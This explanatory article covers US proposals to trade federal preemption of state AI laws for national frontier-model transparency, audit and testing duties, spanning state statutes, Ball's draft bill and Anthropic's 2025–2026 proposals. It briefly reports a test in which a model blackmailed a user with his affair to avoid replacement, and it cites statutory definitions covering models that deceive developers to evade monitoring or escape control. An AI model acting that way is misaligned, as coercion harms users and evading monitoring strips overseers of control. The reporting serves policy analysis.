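# Proposals to trade state preemption for a federal frontier AI transparency standard

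## What preemption is, and why a trade came to be proposed

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same subject. In American AI policy since 2025, the word has referred more specifically to proposals that Congress bar the states from passing some or all of their own AI laws. Several of these proposals offer a trade. States would lose the power to regulate how companies develop the most capable AI models. In exchange, the companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, would have to publish safety plans and report serious incidents under a national standard, and in later versions submit to outside audits. Statutes and bills call the most capable models frontier models, and mostly define them as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. By December 2026 no such trade had become law.

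### How federal law displaces state law

Congress's power to preempt state law comes from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law supreme over conflicting state law. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) explains that preemption can be express or implied. Preemption is express when a federal statute names the state laws it overrides. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for instance, bars states from regulating airline "rates, routes, or services". Preemption is implied when a court infers it from the structure and purpose of a federal statute. A court may find federal regulation so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that no room remains for the states. Lawyers call this field preemption, and nuclear safety is a standard example. A court may also find that state and federal law conflict, either because nobody could obey both or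 because the state law obstructs Congress's purpose.

An express preemption clause does not rule out implied preemption. In a case on car safety, the Supreme Court found that a federal scheme displaced state claims that the statute's preemption clause did not reach. If Congress wants some state laws to survive, it should therefore say so in a savings clause. A one-page guide from Duke University (2022) notes that the effect of such a clause depends on its specific wording. Courts sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to override the states' traditional powers over health and safety. But the Supreme Court has applied that presumption unevenly, and since 2016 lower courts have disagreed about whether it covers express clauses, so the drafters of an AI bill cannot rely on it.

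How much room the states keep depends on whether the federal rule is a floor, which they may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. National nutrition labeling rules are a ceiling that states may enforce but not change. Ceilings also vary in how much state law they displace. Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, an essay for the law and policy site Lawfare, argues that the state laws Congress displaces should match the federal rules it supplies, in the strictest case one for one. A federal bill with whistleblower protections and transparency duties for frontier developers would then override state laws on those two subjects for the same developers, but leave state rules on self-driving cars alone.

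Drafters have two common ways of softening a ceiling. One is a sunset, a date on which the provision expires and the states regain their power unless Congress renews it. The other is an exemption for generally applicable laws, which spares statutes that apply to AI only incidentally, as they do to other technologies. Such an exemption would spare a state's ordinary fraud law but not a state law on AI safety plans.

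Congress has seldom preempted state law without putting a federal replacement in place. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) describe this pattern in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, after reviewing a century of cases for the Carnegie Endowment, from nuclear power to genetically modified food. They add that the Supreme Court does not let Congress bar states from legislating in a field unless Congress also regulates the private actors in it. The airline act looks like an exception because it also cut back federal regulation, but its preemption was narrow. Bullock points out that state laws on pilot licensing, airport zoning and damaged luggage stayed in force.

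### What the state frontier laws require

California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have passed laws on frontier models. The laws share most of their text, and their main duties fall on large frontier developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million.

Such a company must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The framework describes how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects the model's weights (the numerical parameters that a thief would need to copy it) and how it manages risks from using the model in-house. It deals with catastrophic risk, which the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.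 The definition applies only if the model contributes by giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, by committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. The statute doesn't specify how safe a model has to be. The company chooses its own thresholds, and the state can fine it for breaking its framework or for making materially false statements about it.

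Every frontier developer also publishes a transparency report with each new model, which many companies already do in the form of a model card. The report covers the model's intended uses and restrictions, and large developers also summarize their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. Developers may redact information to protect trade secrets and security. They must also report critical safety incidents to a state agency. Theft of weights or loss of control counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. No injury is required when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, as long as this happens outside a test designed to elicit deception and materially raises catastrophic risk.

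| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025; final version March 2026 | July 2026 |
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
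| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

All three states shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Illinois's main addition is the audit. Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the company, sees unredacted material, and checks whether the company has substantially met the law's framework and reporting duties. The company then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the findings.

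The states wrote these laws with a federal rule in mind. California and New York each let a developer meet the incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that the state has designated as equivalent or stricter, although New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still requires a copy of each report. Illinois will accept an equivalent federal rule in place of its whole act, but only if that rule includes independent audits. California's SB 53 also expressly gives way to any federal law that preempts it. When New York finished its law in March 2026, there was no federal incident-reporting standard to designate, as the law firm Davis Polk observed.

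### Three attempts without a federal replacement

The first serious push for preemption offered the states nothing in return. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". The moratorium exempted generally applicable laws and, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, laws that legislators could describe as facilitating AI. It would have blocked enforcement of almost all other state AI laws, including those against pornographic deepfakes. The Senate version made the moratorium a condition of new federal broadband money.

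Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors were among those who opposed the moratorium. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican behind the provision, agreed with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee to cut it to five years and exempt more state laws, but the deal collapsed during the final round of votes, as Inside Privacy recounts. On July 1, 2025, the Senate, including Cruz, voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium. Axios (2025) reported that Republican objectors thought their own states had AI laws worth keeping and disliked putting broadband grants at risk.

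Much of the opposition was to the lack of a federal replacement for state laws, and did not rule out preemption itself. Blackburn's stated reason, according to MeriTalk, was that Congress could not block the states until it had passed protections of its own. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee and co-sponsor of the amendment, said the vote left room to work on a national framework. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had complained in an op-ed that the moratorium would leave "no national policy as a backstop". The committee's Democrats reprinted that line in *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*.

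House Republicans tried again that autumn to enact the moratorium, this time through the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. They had still not published a text in late November, when Bullock judged the effort unlikely to succeed. The provision was out of the bill by December, and Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* describes the effort as a second failed attempt.

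President Trump then acted alone, issuing Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and to declare states that had them ineligible for certain broadband funds. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to look for ways to preempt state laws under their existing powers. None of this displaced any state law, because an executive order only instructs federal agencies, and Congress had given those agencies no statute that overrode state AI law. The Cato Institute points out in an analysis that a later president could revoke the order and that, unless courts rule against the states, the law stays much as it was.

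The order's record by the following summer supports this. Jung (2026), who is sympathetic to federal preemption, reports in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that only one agency, the Justice Department, met its March deadline. The task force had some success in Colorado, whose 2024 AI Act required developers to take steps to prevent discrimination. Elon Musk's company X.AI sued in April 2026, the department joined the suit, and within weeks a court had blocked enforcement. Colorado's legislators moved to replace the act with a narrower one. But Jung argues that a lawsuit challenges only one law at a time, and that the government has to prove that law unconstitutional or otherwise unlawful.

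In some states, pressure worked faster than litigation. A frontier bill in Tennessee lost most of its content after the White House intervened, according to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*, and a liability bill in Missouri drew warnings about $900 million in broadband funds. New York and Illinois completed their frontier laws anyway. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to legislate.

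### Is there a patchwork?

The case for a single national rule rests on the claim that fifty sets of state rules would be costly, and for frontier models this claim has some economic logic. A developer spends enormous sums training a model once and then sells much the same product everywhere. Building a different model for each state would be expensive, so one state's rule on how to train or test models tends to become a rule for all. An essay in Lawfare objects on federalism grounds that one state's experiment ends up changing the AI that residents of other states use. The volume of legislation also looks alarming. In July 2025, nearly 100 state AI laws were in force and nearly 1,000 more had been proposed, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*.

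Raw counts are poor evidence, however. Fu and Phillips-Robins examined the 107 AI laws that 41 states passed in 2024. Twenty-two states had banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual imagery, and seventeen had restricted or required labels on AI in political advertising. Many of the remaining laws set up study commissions or funded research. Only Colorado had put extensive duties on developers. Consistent with this, the International Center for Law & Economics concluded from its survey of state bills that most state AI law would survive federal preemption. But it warns that a rule about using AI can work as a rule about building it if the only way to comply is to redesign the model.

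The frontier laws themselves appear to be converging. New York's original bill would have barred the release of models that posed "unreasonable" risks; the final version dropped this and moved close to California's text. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and says they amount to a de facto national standard. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same core duties across state bills, including those pending in Michigan and Massachusetts, and notes that the most burdensome proposals have failed. The enacted laws do differ, but mostly in ways that let a company comply with all of them at once. For example, a company that reports every incident within 72 hours also satisfies California's 15-day rule.

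That leaves a smaller burden than the slogan suggests, though not zero. Companies must deal with three agencies and pay for filings in New York and Illinois. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) advises them to fit the Illinois duties into compliance programs built for the other two states. The patchwork argument is stronger as a forecast that state laws will diverge. Illinois mandated audits less than a year after California passed its disclosure law, and the next state doesn't have to copy either. Bullock, writing before New York and Illinois had finished their laws, called the fear of state overregulation legitimate but still speculative. He also granted that early rules on a young technology can be hard to undo. On the evidence so far, the argument supports a national rule for model development better than it supports anything as broad as the 2025 moratorium.

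### What each side has to trade

Developers want one rulebook, and fear of more state laws gives them a reason to accept federal duties to get it. Such a trade becomes possible when an industry fears multiplying state requirements more than any single federal rule. Fu and Phillips-Robins interpret the history of earlier preemption laws this way. Car makers opposed California's emissions limits in the early 1960s, then argued that California was a special case, and asked for national standards only once New York and Pennsylvania began considering their own rules. In 1967 Congress overrode state emissions rules, with a waiver for California, and the industry adapted to two standards.

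Safety advocates have a different reason to negotiate, since some of what they want requires federal action. A state can require a company to publish a safety plan, but it cannot direct a federal agency to test a model for its usefulness to a foreign military, or draw on classified knowledge to judge the result. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, is the federal body responsible for that work. As of June 2026, it tested models before release under agreements with five companies, and a White House executive order issued that month kept such access voluntary. It would take an act of Congress to make that access compulsory, give CAISI a durable budget, or protect whistleblowers in states that have no such law of their own.

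The third party to the bargain is the Republican leadership in the Senate. The moratorium failed in 2025 under a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority. An ordinary bill needs 60 votes to end a filibuster, the Senate's device for blocking legislation by prolonging debate. In late 2025, that meant winning over seven Democrats, and Bullock expected them to ask for substantive federal AI rules in return. He thought this opportunity would most likely lead to nothing.

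## Dean Ball's 2025 draft statute and other analysts' designs

In autumn 2025, soon after California enacted SB 53, Dean Ball published a complete draft bill that paired preemption with federal duties on developers. He had recently left the White House, where he was the main staff drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to Big Think's author profile, *Dean Ball*. He is now a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. He explained his reasons for the bill in *Be It Enacted*, an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional.

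### The bill clause by clause

*Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) starts from the common law, the body of rules that judges develop case by case, including the duty to take reasonable care. Its opening findings state that this tradition suits a fast-changing technology better than fixed regulations or licenses. The bill creates no new right to sue. Under the bill, a court hearing a claim about harm from AI should consider how the developer distributed the model, such as through downloadable weights or a hosted service, and who had "material control", meaning the technical ability and legal authority to direct the system in the setting where the harm occurred.

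Ball's reason is that AI companies are already exposed to lawsuits in a way that internet companies mostly have not been. Section 230, a federal statute, shields online platforms from much liability for what their users post, and he thinks AI developers have no comparable shield, so Congress doesn't need to write new liability law yet. Ramakrishnan, a professor at Yale Law School, supports this view, arguing that negligence law is flexible enough for general-purpose models and takes account of the benefits that a risky activity brings to others. But Fathom, an organization where Ball is also a fellow, points out that courts set the standard of care only after someone has been hurt, and that the judges and jurors who set it are not experts. Ball's disclosure rules would help a little, since courts could compare a company's conduct with its published safety plan, but they would still do so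 only after the harm.

The bill has two disclosure duties with different thresholds. One requires any developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over the previous 36 months to publish a "safety and security framework", Ball's term for a frontier AI framework. It covers much the same topics as the state frameworks, and must also give the conditions under which the company would stop training or deployment. The company must name the executives responsible, keep the people who evaluate models separate from those who run products, and say when it will use outside evaluators. If it redacts anything, it must explain why and keep the unredacted version for five years.

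Ball thinks the evidence that frontier models can help with cyberattacks and synthetic biology is strong enough to justify a modest step. He expects government rules on how to reduce those risks to cause more problems than they solve. He therefore thinks companies should choose their own methods and tell the public about them, which most frontier developers were already doing.

The other duty is to publish a model specification, a document that describes the behavior the developer intends, the rules that no user can override, and the order of priority when instructions conflict. An annex must cover protections for minors. The duty applies to developers of language models made primarily for children, and to developers with at least 25 million monthly users in the United States whose products minors might foreseeably use. Ball believes American families care most about questions such as what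 a chatbot does when a child talks about suicide, or whether its developer has built in a political slant. The law would not prescribe how models should behave on these questions.

He separated the thresholds because the two kinds of risk arise in different companies. Character.AI, which makes popular companion chatbots, probably has enough users to need a model specification but does too little research to need a safety framework. Safe Superintelligence spends heavily on research and plans to release no product until it has built superintelligence, so it would need a framework but not a specification. Covering such a company is an advantage over the state laws, which would exempt it from their main duties because a company with no product is unlikely to meet their $500 million revenue test.

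The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would enforce both duties by treating a violation as an unfair or deceptive practice, and it could seek civil penalties and court orders. It could also write rules on matters such as how to count users. Ball's essay doesn't explain why he chose the FTC, but the agency suits a disclosure law because it already polices misleading statements to consumers. The Commerce Department could publish voluntary technical guidance and recognize qualified outside evaluators. Companies would have 180 days to publish their first documents and 30 days to correct technical defects.

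In return, the bill bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in four areas:

- algorithmic pricing, meaning the use of AI to set or recommend prices;
- algorithmic discrimination, in areas such as hiring, housing and credit;
- disclosure mandates;
- mental health, including compulsive use and self-harm.

The bar applies only to obligations that regulate how developers build, train, evaluate or release models. States keep their generally applicable laws and may still regulate the people who use AI. In Ball's examples, a state could restrict how its therapists use chatbots or forbid its agencies to buy a particular system, but it could not make a developer change a model to serve customers there. Notice & Comment, a Yale Journal on Regulation blog, published a constitutional argument for a similar limit, based on the principle that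 a state's authority ends at its borders, however large its economy. Ball picked the four areas because he could foresee conflicting or premature laws in them, and he admits the scope is imperfect.

The bar would last three years. Ball argues that Americans don't yet agree on what AI is or what they want from it, and that legislators should hold off while the public works that out. The disclosure duties would have no end date, so unless Congress acted again, developers would lose their protection from state law after three years but still owe the federal disclosures.

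### What Ball's trade exchanges

The main federal duty in Ball's bill concerns catastrophic risk, but its list of subjects barred to the states does not name frontier safety. The list does include "disclosure mandates," defined to cover any requirement to disclose an AI system's capabilities, its limitations, or "safety or impact assessments" of it. That definition covers state laws that make developers publish safety frameworks and risk assessments, so the bill would preempt the central duties of SB 53 and of the New York and Illinois laws that followed.

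It is less certain how far the bill would preempt state laws on frontier safety. California had already enacted SB 53, and a court would have to decide whether its obligations counted as "new". The bill bars states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, whereas in his essay Ball describes only a ban on enacting them. Read literally, the bill would not cover whistleblower laws or New York's original proposal to block the release of models that posed unreasonable risks, because neither is a disclosure mandate. It would therefore displace mild state laws on frontier safety and leave room for much harsher ones. Ball is very unlikely to have wanted this, because he specifically criticizes state rules on training and release in his findings.

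Bullock called the requirements in Ball's bill slightly stronger than those in existing state transparency laws, which seems right for the contents of the safety framework. But the bill has no counterpart to California's transparency reports, and on incidents it requires only that a company describe its own reporting commitments in its framework. If the bill preempted California's incident reporting requirement, the federal government would not necessarily receive incident reports instead.

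On frontier safety, the bill replaces state disclosure with federal disclosure, and neither side gains much. Developers would mostly gain relief from other state AI laws, on discrimination, pricing and mental health. The only new federal duty in those areas is the model specification, with its annex on minors. People who want state rules on hiring algorithms would give them up for three years in exchange for a safety framework they hadn't asked for.

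Bullock thought the mental health category was much too broad. He suspected that Ball meant state laws on AI systems that provide therapy, and suggested writing that into the bill. As drafted, the category covers psychological harm from an AI system's design generally, and could block a law about how developers train chatbots to respond to suicidal users. Bullock took no position on whether the overall trade was good policy, but thought the bill came close to the right balance between overregulation by states and premature preemption by Congress.

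### Other ways to divide the work

Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, would rather Congress proceed issue by issue. Anton Leicht answered Ball within about a week in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, which proposed stronger federal duties. David Beier, once chief domestic policy adviser to Vice President Al Gore, described how to divide subjects between the federal government and the states in The Regulatory Review's *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence*. The Foundation for American Innovation, Ball's think tank, gave its view in *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026).

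| Design | Federal duty | State laws displaced | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullock | Disclosure, incident reports, whistleblower protection; in 2026 also audits | Those with a federal counterpart | Perhaps two years |
| Leicht | Light testing before release, or rules for the company as a whole | Frontier laws and selected others | No fixed term |
| Beier in The Regulatory Review | Binding safety standards | Laws like SB 53, once a similar federal law exists | No end date |
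| Foundation for American Innovation | Frontier disclosure; age checks for minors | Burdensome state AI laws, but not general child safety laws | No end date |

Bullock prefers narrow, one-to-one preemption because he thinks nobody can tell, early in a technology's life, which of its problems will turn out to be local. His best example is electricity. Cities regulated it first, and states began to take over in 1907. In 1935, after courts had struck down state rules on interstate sales, Congress gave a federal agency authority over the wholesale market and left retail sales to the states. States and localities also kept control of licensing electricians and burying power lines. A legislator in the 1890s could not have divided these responsibilities even passably well. Bullock concludes that Congress should first decide what it wants to regulate in AI, then displace the state laws on that subject,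 and revisit the boundary as it learns more. If Congress later built a fuller federal regime for frontier safety, it could justifiably displace more state law.

Congress struggles to pass one AI law and may not pass the series of them that this plan requires. In the meantime, a bad state rule can become entrenched. Bullock grants both points but replies that a bad state law builds support for overriding it, as Colorado's AI Act did before it took effect. Fu and Phillips-Robins, who also recommend starting with transparency and revisiting the boundary later, give a stronger example. In 2014 Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a bill that barred such state laws and set a far weaker federal standard. Congress can evidently act quickly when an industry is alarmed enough. But experts broadly agreed that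 these foods posed no additional risk, and they have no comparable agreement about frontier AI.

Leicht complained that Ball's bill mostly wrote SB 53 into federal law. Safety advocates who supported it would risk their alliances with child safety groups and labor unions, and he didn't think they would do that for something California already had. He thought a deal needed at least fairly hands-off testing before release, or else "entity-based" regulation, which attaches duties to a company rather than to each model. In return, developers would get preemption that went somewhat beyond frontier safety, and safety advocates would agree not to load the bill with provisions on other harms. Leicht doubts that advocates could get more by waiting, even though public concern about AI is rising. He says the concern is about jobs and children, and that a frontier safety clause in someone else's bill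 is the first thing negotiators will cut.

Bullock came to the opposite conclusion about breadth. In *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026), he called it politically senseless to displace child safety laws, which have powerful supporters, in exchange for a federal bill that doesn't address child safety. He thought it would be "a very reasonable compromise" to give up state rules on disclosure, incident reports and audits for robust federal rules on the same subjects, but that the June 2026 draft in Congress went well beyond that.

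Beier's compact divides powers by subject. The federal government would take the lead on national security, cybersecurity, and biological and chemical weapons. States would keep control of data centers because their utility commissions have decades of experience with electricity and water. State courts would continue to hear fraud and negligence suits. Some in industry would have preferred voluntary federal standards, as would the Trump administration, by Beier's account. He replies that voluntary standards work only under a credible threat of regulation, and cites the 2008 financial crisis. A bigger problem is that he doesn't expressly assign hiring algorithms or companion chatbots to either level of government, though they are among the subjects on which preemption is most disputed. He would also let any "directionally similar" federal law replace SB 53, and a weaker law might qualify.

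Analysts also disagree about whether preemption should come before or after a federal framework. The Foundation for American Innovation described a consensus, formed by March 2026, that there should be no preemption without a national framework. It welcomed the White House's legislative plan of that month but noted that the plan contained no transparency or testing duties for frontier developers and no whistleblower protection, and it urged Congress to adopt national disclosure rules soon. Two months earlier, R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) had called for the reverse order, with temporary preemption of certain state laws while Congress worked on a framework. Bullock had already criticized that order, arguing that once states are preempted, Congress has less reason to return to the subject and nobody learns from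 experience which state rules work.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) shares his view that the states' experiments are useful. It would build a federal law from the core duties that the state bills share and leave out ideas that failed, such as the shutdown capability that California's vetoed 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required. The weakness of this method is that duties survive in a legislature partly because companies were willing to accept them. CSIS acknowledges this, calling the most widely accepted measures a minimum common denominator.

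A few analysts would let states keep regulating AI permanently. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report for the Center for American Progress, favors a federal floor modeled on the Clean Air Act. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, would make preemption conditional and combine federal baselines with joint rulemaking and waivers for states. Neither design gives developers the single rulebook they want, so they would have little reason to accept new federal duties in return.

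### Where the designs part ways

A preemption statute can list the subjects states may not regulate, as Ball's draft does, or use a general clause. Bullock praised Ball's list because it identified the displaced laws more precisely than any other public proposal at the time. As described above, however, a harsher state law survives if its subject is not on the list. A general clause, such as one covering every state law on the development of AI models, closes that gap but leaves the courts to decide what counts as development.

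Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* doubts that rules about AI development can be consistently separated from rules about deployment. A state requirement to audit training data for bias before a model reaches consumers, for example, could count as either. Exempting "generally applicable" laws is no easier, since the phrase has no history in preemption statutes. A law requiring bias audits of automated hiring tools enforces a general ban on discrimination, yet its text is specific to AI.

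Out of Control's *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply to Bullock's 2026 essay, defends the general clause. If the statute covers only "model" development and defines a model as a set of trained weights, most state AI laws fall outside it because they regulate products built on models. A chatbot operator, for example, can usually comply with child safety rules through filters, account settings and human review, without retraining the model. This argument is persuasive for most existing laws, but less so for a future law that only retraining could satisfy. Ball's bill would have the same problem because it combines a list with a limit to development and release.

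**Temporary or permanent preemption.** Bullock thought even Ball's three-year preemption might be too long, noting that ChatGPT had not been released three years before he wrote. Permanent preemption would give companies more certainty, but they would no longer need to return to Congress, so anyone seeking stronger federal rules would lose much of their leverage. Under Ball's bill, developers who wanted an extension would have to bargain for it.

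**Disclosure alone or disclosure with audits.** Ball's draft would require companies to explain when they use outside evaluators, but not to hire any. By 2026, Bullock saw this approach falling short in California, where xAI had complied with SB 53 by publishing a framework that described its practices only in cursory, general terms. Audits can fail in a similar way. Illinois lets developers pay their own auditors, which Bullock thinks will reward the auditors who cause the least trouble, and the state has no explicit power to write detailed rules to prevent this. A federal agency could license auditors and police their conflicts of interest.

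Legislators have wavered on whether to require outside audits. California added a requirement for outside evaluators to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before passage. New York also dropped a similar requirement, and Illinois later made audits mandatory.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would go beyond audits by having the federal government set minimum standards for safety frameworks and independent assessors verify compliance. Its August 2026 blueprint, *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* (ARI, 2026), objects that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and that the three leading developers have each retreated from or worked around their own commitments. Ball's objection to prescriptive rules applies fully here, because someone in government would have to decide what adequate means while the science is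 still immature. Without such a standard, though, an auditor can confirm that a company followed its own framework but has no agreed way to judge whether the framework was good enough.

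## Anthropic's proposals, from disclosure in 2025 to government testing in 2026

### Disclosure alone in 2025

On June 5, 2025, before Ball proposed exchanging preemption for disclosure, Dario Amodei published an article in The New York Times calling for a federal transparency standard instead of the ten-year moratorium the Senate was considering. He accepted that a patchwork of state laws could be burdensome and could weaken the country against China, according to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*, but he called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" for a technology changing this fast. To show that the risks were real, he described a test in which a user gave Anthropic's latest model access to his emails and told it that a newer model would soon replace it. The model threatened to reveal the user's affair to his wife unless he dropped the plan.

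Amodei's standard would require developers to adopt and publish policies for testing their models, and to disclose what they had done about the risks they found. States could pass equally narrow transparency laws in the meantime, and a national standard could later supersede them. Amodei was therefore already willing in June 2025 to accept preemption in exchange for disclosure alone.

A month later, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) gave the details. Anthropic offered the proposal as a template for federal, state or international rules that would cover only the largest developers, with cutoffs such as annual revenue of about $100 million, or research or capital spending of about $1 billion a year. Each developer would publish a "secure development framework", Anthropic's term at the time for a frontier AI framework, and certify that it was complying. The framework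 would have to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, and harm from models acting autonomously in ways their developers did not intend. The developer would also publish a system card with each new model, a document much like California's transparency report.

The proposal included no incident reports, outside evaluators, enforcement agency or fines. It mainly prohibited lying about compliance with the framework. Anthropic reasoned that if such a lie were clearly illegal, existing whistleblower laws would protect employees who reported it. The proposal contained nothing about displacing state law. Anthropic later endorsed California's SB 53, although it had "long advocated for a federal framework", as it wrote that December.

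### Why Anthropic moved beyond disclosure

By June 2026, Anthropic thought disclosure was no longer enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published that month, Amodei explained why he had once thought it was the right policy. In 2023 and 2024 he expected that AI might eventually help people make biological weapons, but nobody knew exactly what form the danger would take or how to test for it. A law written then would probably have regulated the wrong things.

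Amodei had seen this happen with Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy. When the company fixed a list of requirements for future models, requirements that mattered little could take 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks weren't on the list. A statute would be harder to rewrite than a company's own policy. Disclosure was meant to supply the evidence for a better-targeted law later. He also admits that disclosure was all that seemed politically possible.

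The evidence that changed Amodei's mind came mostly from one model, Claude Mythos Preview. It found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Anthropic's summary of its proposals, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Amodei took this as proof that AI models now mattered to national security.

The argument is strong for cyberattacks, but it still relied on a forecast for biological weapons and loss of control, since Amodei wrote only that these risks might follow soon. His earlier worry about regulating too soon therefore still applied to part of his new proposal. Anthropic partly addressed this by proposing that a government agency review at least once a year which developers the rules cover, and it expected the list of risks to change as well.

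### The testing regime of June 2026

According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic published the essay alongside a detailed proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework*, eight days after OpenAI published its own proposal. Amodei compared frontier models to airplanes, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He wanted rules modeled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with mandatory testing and government power to block or reverse a release.

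The framework in Anthropic (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws, if they also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. As in Ball's bill, the spending test could cover a company with no product.

The developer would first test its model for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. It would publish a system card when it released a model that was materially more capable than its earlier ones or had materially weaker safeguards. Every six months it would publish a risk report on all its public models and any substantially riskier model it used only in-house. The report should contain enough information for an outsider to reach roughly the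 same view of the risk as someone with all the company's information.

An independent evaluator would then examine the unredacted report, with access to the company's most capable models, and question its staff. The evaluator would publish a review saying whether it disagreed with the company's assessment of each risk. The company generally couldn't restrict what the evaluator published, apart from confidential details. Unlike Illinois's auditors, the evaluator would also judge whether the company's models are as safe as it claims.

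A government agency would review these documents and could act on any of four violations:

- the company had not completed or published a required document or evaluation;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator did not get enough time or access;
- the company's assessment or the evaluator's review found that its models, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards.

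The agency could then fine the company, bar it from releasing further models until it corrected the violation, or, in extreme cases, restrict the use of models it had already released. Separate civil penalties for failing to test, publish or report would rise with repeated violations and with the company's global revenue. Anthropic names no amounts, but the penalties for a company of its size could far exceed the states' maximum fines.

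Anthropic presents the power to block a release as a set of options, so it is less clear who would have the final say. Under one option, the agency would have to ask a court, with a provisional order available if the danger was imminent. Another would let the agency act only on the four violations, not on its own assessment of risk. Anthropic wants such limits to prevent political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. This concern soon became a practical one for the company. Two days after it published the framework, the Commerce Department put export controls on its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to a letter reproduced in *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026). The department lifted the controls within weeks.

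If an agency can't use its own judgment, an evaluator who misses a danger may leave the government with no grounds to intervene. Anthropic expects some companies to seek out lenient evaluators, and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. It would prefer that a government agency eventually be able to do the evaluations itself.

The framework is also less strict than the comparison with aviation implies. The FAA certifies an aircraft design before airlines can carry passengers in it, but Anthropic's framework doesn't require government approval or a completed outside evaluation before a model is released. The evaluator reviews the company's latest six-monthly report, so the public could be using a new model for months before an outsider assesses it.

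### What Anthropic would let Congress preempt

The framework sets two main conditions on preemption. Congress should not override state law unless it enacts a federal regime that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework". Even then, it should displace state rules only on the specific functions it takes over, such as testing models for catastrophic risk, licensing evaluators, or closely related reporting. This is close to Bullock's one-to-one preemption.

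Anthropic would also rule out field preemption and any other implied preemption of state law. Courts would resolve ambiguity in the states' favor. People could still sue under state law, and a company could not defend itself merely by showing that it had followed the federal rules. If Congress passed no strong law, states would keep their full authority. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* described this position as an attack on the White House's push for preemption.

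Under the first condition, the standard for a federal law is Anthropic's framework rather than existing state law. The framework gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, a weaker requirement than the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois. A federal law that copied the framework exactly could displace those shorter deadlines. The condition is also hard to apply to the blocking power, because the framework offers several versions of that power and lets policymakers start with a lighter one.

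In its June proposals, Anthropic did not endorse or oppose any frontier safety bill by name. It said only that the blocking power it wanted went beyond existing proposals in Congress. The company then wrote its own bill and shared it with a few congressional offices. Politico obtained the confidential draft in October.

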